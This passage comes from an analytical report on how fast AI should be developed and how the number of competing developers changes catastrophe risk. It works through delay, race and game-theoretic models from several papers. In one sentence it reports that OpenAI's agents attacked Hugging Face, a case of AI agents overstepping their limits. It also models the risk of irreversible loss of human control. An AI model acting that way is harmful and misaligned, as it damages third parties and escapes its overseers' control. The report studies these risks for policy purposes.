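Growiec and Prettner reach a far higher figure. With logarithmic utility, their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of annual consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption growing by 30% a year would return to its starting level in about seven years, which makes the sacrifice less extreme than it sounds. But the figure is the most the planner would give up to eliminate the risk completely, which nobody can currently do.

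Gilson reports that Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research, because competing AI companies are unlikely to pay for enough safety work themselves. The tax would also make training more expensive, which could slow development.

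## Checking whether slower development is safer

Slowing AI development would give safety researchers more time, but it would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Danger that builds up and danger that comes with a step

State risk is danger that builds up with time spent in a situation. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch adds some chance of nuclear war. Step risk is the danger of taking a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting does not add to step risk, and preparation may reduce it. Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and McAleese uses it in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) to ask when superintelligence should arrive.

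Suppose that launching advanced AI today would carry a 10% risk of extinction, and that safety research lowers this risk by about a tenth each year. Until the launch, other dangers have a yearly chance b of causing extinction, and a successful launch ends them. If people wait t years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

(1 − 0.1e^(−0.1t)) × e^(−bt).

The part in brackets is the chance of surviving the launch, which rises as research proceeds. The other part is the chance of surviving the wait, which falls. The product is largest when

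t = 10 × ln[(0.01 + 0.1b)/b].

If other dangers run at 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 23 years. At 1% a year, it is about one year.

| Delay | Risk from the launch | Total risk, other dangers at 0.1% a year | Total risk, other dangers at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.95% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| 23 years | 1.0% | 3.3% | 21.3% |
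| 50 years | 0.07% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

When other dangers are small, a long delay removes about two-thirds of the total risk. When they are large, even the best delay barely lowers the risk, and a 23-year delay more than doubles it. The calculation counts only extinction and ignores people who would die of ordinary causes during the delay.

The best delay therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI. McAleese cites an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, or 0.0001% a year, which is far too low to justify hurrying. Nuclear and biological weapons matter more. Growiec and Prettner's guesses about them imply a yearly risk of perhaps 0.03%, which would make the best delay about 35 years. But that yearly risk could rise as biotechnology improves. Existing AI models also add to state risk, because people could keep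 misusing them while developers waited to build stronger ones.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. If so, delay is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about one percentage point a year to other risks. He calls his estimates very uncertain, but argues that they only need to be within the right order of magnitude when the risks being compared differ by several orders of magnitude.

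The example also assumes that a successful launch would end every other danger. If those dangers pose a combined risk of 1% a year and AI would remove only half of it, each year of waiting adds only 0.5 percentage points of avoidable risk, and the best delay grows from one year to about seven.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case for speed. It argues that faster technological development can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even though it may raise the yearly risk for a while.

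Faster development can reduce risk by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose people know how to engineer a deadly pathogen but not how to stop one, and this carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If defences take 50 years to develop, the total risk is about 40%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defences arrive in 25 years and the total risk is about 22%.

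The other reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, as in Jones's models. Under good policy, the yearly risk would first rise as technology became more dangerous, then fall as people spent more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

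Step risk complicates the argument. In a discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader recalled Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys its inventors. Drawing faster brings out a black ball sooner but does not make the urn more likely to contain one. A later version of the paper, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), also says that only running dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. It adds that faster growth increases step risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. That could happen if researchers running several experiments at once had less time to learn from each.

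Suppose a society at its present speed would face a 4% state risk and a 1% step risk before reaching safety. If moving g times as fast divides the state risk by g and multiplies the step risk by g, the total risk is roughly 4/g + g percent. This is lowest at twice the present speed, where it is 4% instead of 5%. If the state risk is 1% and the step risk is 9%, the total is roughly 1/g + 9g percent, which is lowest at a third of the present speed, where it is 6% instead of 10%.

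As long as any state risk exists, the safest speed is above zero, because people who permanently stop developing technology remain exposed to that risk. According to the later version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of growth "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that AI companies in 2026 are moving at or below the safest speed.

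The 2024 result also concerns sector-neutral acceleration, which speeds up everything alike, including defences and safety research. Pacing AI would slow capabilities while safety research, medicine and the rest of the economy carried on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem is therefore compatible with pacing, and it doesn't justify speeding up AI capabilities alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that large numbers of people and computers help more with building unsafe AI than with building safe AI. If he is right, even sector-neutral acceleration would favour unsafe AI.

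*Existential Risk and Growth* also says in its abstract that extreme enough policy failures could reverse the result. Even if a rich society is willing to pay for safety, its government may not make anyone pay for it. Spending on AI safety is far below what even cautious readings of Jones's figures would support, which suggests that wealth does not automatically lead to protection.

### Choosing a pace while people are still learning

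People may also want to go slowly because they don't yet know how dangerous a technology is. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is good, society gains 1 unit a year for eleven years. If it is harmful, society loses 50 units and cannot undo the damage. Deploying it now is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 50, or 4.9 units. If a year's wait would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9 units, because society would deploy only the good version. If the wait would reveal nothing, waiting and then deploying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 units, which is less than deploying now.

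*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast society should adopt a new technology while it is still learning about the risks. In the model, the best plan is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, the model also implies that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

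People can learn about a technology by waiting, but some faults show up only when it is widely used. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning in a model where a technology is either good or bad and nobody can scale it back down. The firm that controls the technology knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society should be, because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

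They find that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology by each date, which moves as the regulator learns more. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, so a firm that scales right up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. A firm that stays below the cap has probably learned something worrying, and because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society should welcome its caution. The regulator therefore never does worse, on average, than it would by running the technology itself, whatever the firm knows or wants. No other policy gives this guarantee without tempting the regulator to change the policy later.

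This supports having a limit, but not any particular speed. A regulator with reassuring evidence could set a limit so high that it hardly affected anyone. The basic model also assumes that the danger is fixed and that only the speed at which people discover it can change. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if safety research or new laws can make a bad technology good over time.

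*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk during the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes his main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Half of that risk is state risk, which comes from running existing models, and the other half is step risk, which comes from building stronger ones.

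A developer in his model divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Each month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3% of all later danger. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month of research, measured so that it multiplies all later danger by e^(−m). Let A be the danger still ahead, and w the danger of standing still for a month. One month's pause at a given point then lowers the total danger by about

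mA − w.

At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and w is only 0.00235. With m at about 0.086, the value that gives the 8.3% reduction, a month's pause lowers the total by 0.117, or about a twelfth. Near the end, little danger remains ahead and the existing model is already very dangerous, so a pause that begins after about month 17 adds risk even if it moves research compute into safety work.

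Gan then considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below about 5% and to delay no milestone by more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, and so can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed.

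Spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late could work, but only if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

These results follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and don't test whether those judgements are right. Gan chose the 8.3% figure so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%, matching the group's estimate for a system of capped risks, so the model isn't evidence that a year's pause would work. Its more useful finding is that the case for delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

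### Unused hardware and a sudden jump

If a pause stopped only the training of new models, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep improving algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could use years of accumulated computing power at once, and AI might advance faster than anyone could adapt. This stockpile is called a hardware overhang. McAleese lists it as a factor that could make AI riskier, and Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) includes it among the ways restraint could backfire. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, still thinks the case for being able to slow AI down is strong.

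The size of the jump depends on how the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that has waited a year can follow its original path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. If the developer pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute to safety work, and then returns to its original pace, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If it starts the pause six weeks later, and after the pause puts the usual share of its much larger compute into capability research, the chance is 20%, still far below 75%.

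Gan's model probably understates the problem because it assumes that the danger of building a stronger AI system depends on how far capabilities advance, not how quickly. The worry about an overhang is that a sudden advance would be more dangerous than a gradual one. Regulators could reduce that risk by lifting limits in stages or by limiting the supply of chips as well as their use.

### Whether investment would return

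A pause might also end the investment boom that pays for AI. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI advances because chips improve and investors keep spending more. The spending depends on momentum and is hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

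Markets react to talk of slowing down, as the September share falls showed, but investors eventually returned after AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and late 1980s. They would have more reason to return now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues from existing models. A slump would also give safety researchers more time, as long as their funding continued.

This objection weakens the one about hardware. A large overhang builds up only if companies keep buying chips during the pause, which they would not do if investment had collapsed. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and at that rate it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. If spending stayed flat and chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, it would grow less than sixfold. Opponents of a pause can fear either outcome, but they should not count the full harm of both.

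### Whether a halt would become permanent

Bostrom has worried that fear of AI could go too far and stop people from ever building it. This would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. wolajacy agrees, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. State risk, which accumulates the longer humanity remains exposed to other dangers, gives this view some support. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance over a thousand years would be 63%.

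A law could also be changed within a thousand years. Earlier in November, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wrote that the risk of not restarting AI for an extremely long time is low. She compares people who fear it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if advanced AI would be so valuable, future people are unlikely to forget about it, and she sees no reason to trust them less than us with the decision.

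Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning for decades, with no sign that they will allow it, which is some evidence that a ban on a technology can last. But cloning offered little to most people, whereas AI already has more than a billion users and could bring great wealth or military power to whoever resumed developing it first. A lasting worldwide ban on AI would have to withstand much more pressure.

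Suppose a pause would cut the extinction risk from 10% to 5%, but might never end. If a permanent halt were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile as long as the chance of permanence was below about 5%. If a permanent halt were half as bad, the limit would be about 11%. If the pause instead cut the extinction risk from 50% to 25%, and a permanent halt were as bad as extinction, the limit would be one in three.

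The chance that a pause becomes permanent also depends on how governments design it. A forum comment, *AI pause can be the best course of action even if the baseline risk of AI ruin were "only" 5%*, argues that people should judge the best pause they could realistically get, rather than one with no safeguards against side effects. An expiry date or a stated safety test for resuming development would make a permanent halt less likely, though a legislature could still extend the ban.

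### Whether researchers have anything to study

A pause may come too early to be useful. Amodei says the question in 2023 was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He says using them to study the dangers of stronger AI was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

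McAleese argued similarly in 2022 that as superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are experimenting on the kind of system that will matter. But this argument applies only to research that needs advanced models. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and learn how to monitor chips. The same reasoning could also justify putting off every pause, since the next model will always be more informative than the present one.

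Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause. If that isn't possible, he thinks cautious companies should wait until the last possible moment to use up their lead over rivals, so that they can study AI on the brink of superintelligence. He calls this plan dangerous. In Gan's scenario, an earlier pause is better. If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time to pause is the start of the 18 months. If it becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, the best time is just after month nine. Pausing at the very end would make sense only if studying the most advanced models made safety research far more productive than that.

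People who agree that researchers now have something to study still disagree about how much time they need. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. AI could do much of the research, and Carlsmith considers this essential because human researchers are too few and too slow. But he adds that AIs would also need time to do the research, and that faster safety research helps little if capabilities advance even faster.

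### Assuming that time itself makes AI safer

How much safety a pause produces depends on the progress researchers make during it, not only on its length. In the example with a 10% starting risk and other dangers at 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years lowers the total risk to about 3% because researchers keep making progress. If they made none, the same wait would raise it to 12%.

The effect is just as large in Gan's model. Suppose the developer pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute to safety and then resumes its original path. Keeping the full-speed risk at 75%, his formula gives these results:

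| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 15% |
| Half as high | 38% |
| A tenth as high | 68% |
| Zero | 76% |

Even if the research is useless, this pause adds only about one percentage point to the risk, because the models at the start are not yet very dangerous. A later pause would add much more. Anyone proposing to slow AI should therefore specify who will do safety research in the extra time, which models they will study and how much compute they will have.

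Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that unilaterally stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to stop. Product work would bring in money but do little to make the next model safer. How much the pause achieved would therefore depend largely on how many staff moved to alignment and how good they were at it.

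## Working out how the number of developers changes the risk

Suppose each developer that launches superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone, independently of the others. With n developers, humanity survives only if every launch goes well, so the total risk is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one developer, about 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

This overstates the danger if the developers use the same methods, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, either all their systems have the fatal fault or none do, and twenty launches are no more dangerous than one. In a more realistic case, there might be a 4% chance that the shared method is fatal, and each developer might add about a 1% chance of a fatal fault of its own. One launch still carries a risk of about 5%, but the total risk grows much more slowly with each launch than it would if the faults were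 independent.

| Developers | Independent faults | Mostly shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |

Both columns assume that every developer launches. If the first successful launch prevented all later ones, the total would stay at 5% however many developers there were. Both columns also assume that a developer is equally careful whether it has no rivals or nineteen, but in most models of AI races, the number of rivals affects how careful developers are.

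### The least cautious developer decides for everyone

Developers may launch too early even if they all want only what is best for humanity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is above zero. A harmful action therefore happens if even one member mistakenly estimates its value to be above zero.

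In their example, the action's true value is −1, and the members' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one member acts is 40% with three members, about 50% with four and 82% with ten.

Many people in the nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying they could do little harm. They multiplied and became the country's most hated pest.

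Members who know about the curse can correct for it by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a member acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of four members should require an estimate of at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues against treating the curse as a flaw that affects all groups. However, a developer that thinks its own judgement is better than its rivals' has little reason to make this correction.

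The curse can also lead to too little action. If every developer had to agree before anyone launched, the most pessimistic one would decide, and humanity might miss out on a safe and useful system. Having fewer developers also doesn't correct errors they share, such as all underestimating the danger for the same reason.

### How rivalry makes each team less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

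A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

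Armstrong and his co-authors look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by being the only one to change its safety level. The result depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes out above 1. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, and costs it something only if it would have won anyway. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

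If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It cuts safety just enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the second team.

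With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Lowering enmity always reduces the risk. With three teams that know nothing about any team's capability, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 halves the risk from 67% to 33%. More teams usually increase the risk, but adding a team can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. If μ is 3, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 8.3% to 7.4%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With ten teams, the risk rises to 50%.

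The model assumes that enough care removes all the danger, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. The model therefore measures only the risk that rivalry adds. Nobody working on superintelligence can count on care removing all the danger.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In more recent models, developers divide a budget between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what we have been calling advanced AI. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first but has less left for safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

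In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number. With more firms, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The critical number also determines how the risk changes if every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner. It is also safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if there are more. Limiting every firm's access to chips could therefore raise the risk per launch in an industry with few firms, even though it would delay the launch.

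*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies Gan's model of the 18 months before AI surpasses top experts to several competing developers. Each one chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Going faster improves its chance of commercial leadership, while most of the added danger falls on the others. In the model, the reduction in danger needed for three developers to accept another month's delay is therefore 33 times as large when they race as when they set one pace together.

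| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

For a single developer, Gan's formula gives the same pace as the common rule, and so the same 6%. He assumes that the total danger doesn't depend on the number of developers if they all devote the same share of compute to research, so the differences in the table come entirely from incentives.

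Gan assumes the 75% risk at full speed, as in his single-developer model, and he chose how strongly an early arrival affects the prize so that three developers would race at full speed. If arriving early mattered half as much, three racing developers would face a 49% risk. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. Competition raises the risk a lot in both cases, but exactly how much depends on a guess about the prize.

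In his model, the race can also slow without any rival leaving it. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would choose the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete. If instead one of three developers slowed to that pace alone, the others would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk would fall to 57%.

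### Whether a worse catastrophe would deter anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers would not hold back, however bad the possible catastrophe. The model has two equal developers. The one that launches pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize V. Otherwise both developers suffer a loss D. If one developer launches first, the other wins nothing but faces the same chance of losing D.

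Because D is the same whoever launches, it drops out of the comparison. Each developer prefers to launch first whenever

πV > I,

although launching makes it better off on average only if

πV > I + (1 − π)D.

Tan calls the gap between these two conditions the suicide region. Suppose a launch costs 1, has an 80% chance of being safe, and makes each developer lose 100 if it goes wrong. Each developer will launch for any prize above 1.25, but gains on average only if the prize is above 26.25. If each would instead lose 1,000, the prize needed to gain on average rises to about 251. Developers will still launch for any prize above 1.25, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region without making them more cautious.

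Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of a safe launch at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and an unsafe launch means a loss of 100. It then thinks going first reduces the expected loss by 10, which is ten times the cost of launching. Both developers may believe they are the safer one. Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to hurry, but in this example the loser would have to receive about 49% of it before developers waited as long as their joint interest requires.

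The result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will launch just as dangerously. Suppose instead that both could hold back, and that a slow, safe project would be worth 5 to each. A developer that raced alone would gain 10 on average, and two racing developers would gain 5 each, but any race would carry a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. One developer's payoffs would then be:

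| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −10 |
| Race | 0 | −5 |

Racing is better only if the rival also races, so both developers may hold back if each trusts the other to do so. If the risk were 1%, racing alone would be worth 9, and each developer would do better to race whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People who say AI companies have no choice but to race usually have this dilemma in mind, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* both reject this model of the AI race. The first adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

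A larger danger also encourages restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily. There is danger only when the more capable firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, so these firms, unlike Tan's developers, can make themselves safer by waiting. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they pace themselves. At intermediate levels, either can happen.

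Firms may prefer restraint only when the danger is very high. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can at top speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, two equally advanced firms would then earn more by pacing together only if racing caused disasters at a rate above 10% a year. The firms in the model care only about lost profits, so anyone who also counts the lives lost should want to slow down at a much lower risk.

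The two models also differ on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they don't know about capabilities, because they choose their precautions only once and would use the information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Their model probably better describes the years before a launch, when developers watch one another and change course.

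### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied split the prize.

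A winner who had chosen unsafe development every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved that chance.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 80–90% higher if an opponent had just chosen it. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

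The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafely next by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafely while their opponent chose safely, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafely again.

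Everyone in the experiment had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether more rivals lead to more risk, or whether people would have been more careful alone. An unsafe choice also risked only the player's own winnings, whereas superintelligence could kill everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but with language models as players. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, so the models are poor substitutes for human executives.

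### Whether competition could make AI safer

Some people expect competing developers to make one another safer. Companies might compete to sell the most reliable AI, and each has a reason to find and publicise its competitors' faults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the effect of competition. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, one commenter argues that developers must make their systems safe in at least some respects for those systems to work in the real world.

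On this argument, safety does not always slow a developer down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution makes the team less likely to win. If precautions raised the score, because safer systems worked or sold better, every team would choose complete safety however many rivals it had. The models with budgets assume a similar trade-off, since a developer cannot use what it spends on safety to go faster.

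The argument also assumes that developers can find one another's faults, but none of these models includes this. We can add it to the first example, in which each developer has an independent 5% chance of a fatal launch. If each rival has a 20% chance of finding another developer's fatal fault in time for it to be fixed, the total risk is 5% for one developer, 9% for three, 7% for ten and 1% for twenty. If that chance is 50%, the total risk for three developers is about 4%, which is lower than for one.

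Rivals could find such faults in time only with access to one another's systems before launch, which they rarely grant. Customers would mostly reward safety they notice, such as code that works. Outside evaluators could do much of the checking without building competing systems, as METR and Redwood Research did when they examined OpenAI's agents. The benefits of scrutiny therefore support adding inspectors more than adding developers.

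### From ten developers to three, and from three to one

These examples differ in what they count as a bad outcome, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

| Example | Ten | Three | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults, 5% each | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| Mostly shared faults | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful launch through the unilateralist's curse | 82% | 40% | 16% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown | 80% | 33% | 0% |
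| Gan | 81% | 75% | 6% |
| Rivals find one fault in five | 7% | 9% | 5% |

Going from ten developers to three removes most of the avoidable risk if the main problem is that many developers could each make a mistake, but it may achieve little if the main problem is pressure from rivals. In Gan's model, four developers already devote all the compute they can to research, so ten would carry the same risk as four. Going from ten to three lowers the risk by only six percentage points, while going from three to one lowers it by 69. In Tan's model, the catastrophe drops out of a developer's comparison of its options however many rivals it has, so the pressure eases only when no rivals remain.

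A common rule for three developers would lower the risk as much as a single project would, so Gan's result does not by itself favour a single project. The single developer in these models also has no rival, whereas a national project with a foreign rival would still be in a race between two.

The risk also depends on how the number of developers falls. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing for superintelligence might lose to a rival, start a war, or build something that nobody can control. Race models usually include losing the race and losing control but leave out war. Racing might lead countries to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. And a country that feared its rival was about to gain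 a decisive lead might attack while it still could. If three developers become one because one of them is pulling ahead, the danger of war could be greatest just before the race ends.

### Treating every race as a race between equals

Tan's model has two identical developers, and in Gan's main results all the developers have the same compute and choose the same speed. Real rivals may be years apart, and the size of the gap can matter more than the number of developers. These models therefore don't prove that any competition leads to recklessness, or that fewer competitors are always safer, though people often cite them as if they did.

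In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading developer can pause while the follower catches up, because the follower adds no danger until it has caught up. But a large gap is not always safe. Tan expects that a developer who sees a rival about to launch might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

In the version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where teams know one another's capabilities, a merger can greatly increase the risk even though it leaves fewer teams. Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The leader is 0.5 ahead, so it chooses complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If the two weaker teams merge and their capabilities add up to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

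## Judging the case for one or a few developers

Supporters of concentrating AI development expect it to lower the risk of human extinction, mainly by removing the rivalry that makes developers careless. Critics often agree that rivalry is dangerous, but they fear that whoever ran the only project could end up ruling everyone else.

### What a single developer could do better

Models of AI races suggest that the pressure to cut corners falls most when the last rival disappears. A single project would also be easier to protect from theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States. A company's caution achieves little if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without safeguards.

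A developer can also use a lead to work on safety, but only if the lead is long enough. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. If the leading American company were two months ahead of the next one and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, it could test a dangerous model for two months before a rival caught up. If the American companies merged, their joint project could test the model for eight months.

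Finally, officials could supervise one project more easily than many. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a more decentralised market could make it harder to control access to powerful AI and coordinate on safety practices.

### Projects for one country or for the West

Calls for a US national project usually invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that a commission advising Congress on China recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Aschenbrenner had predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that by around 2026 or 2027 the US government would be considering whether it needed such a project.

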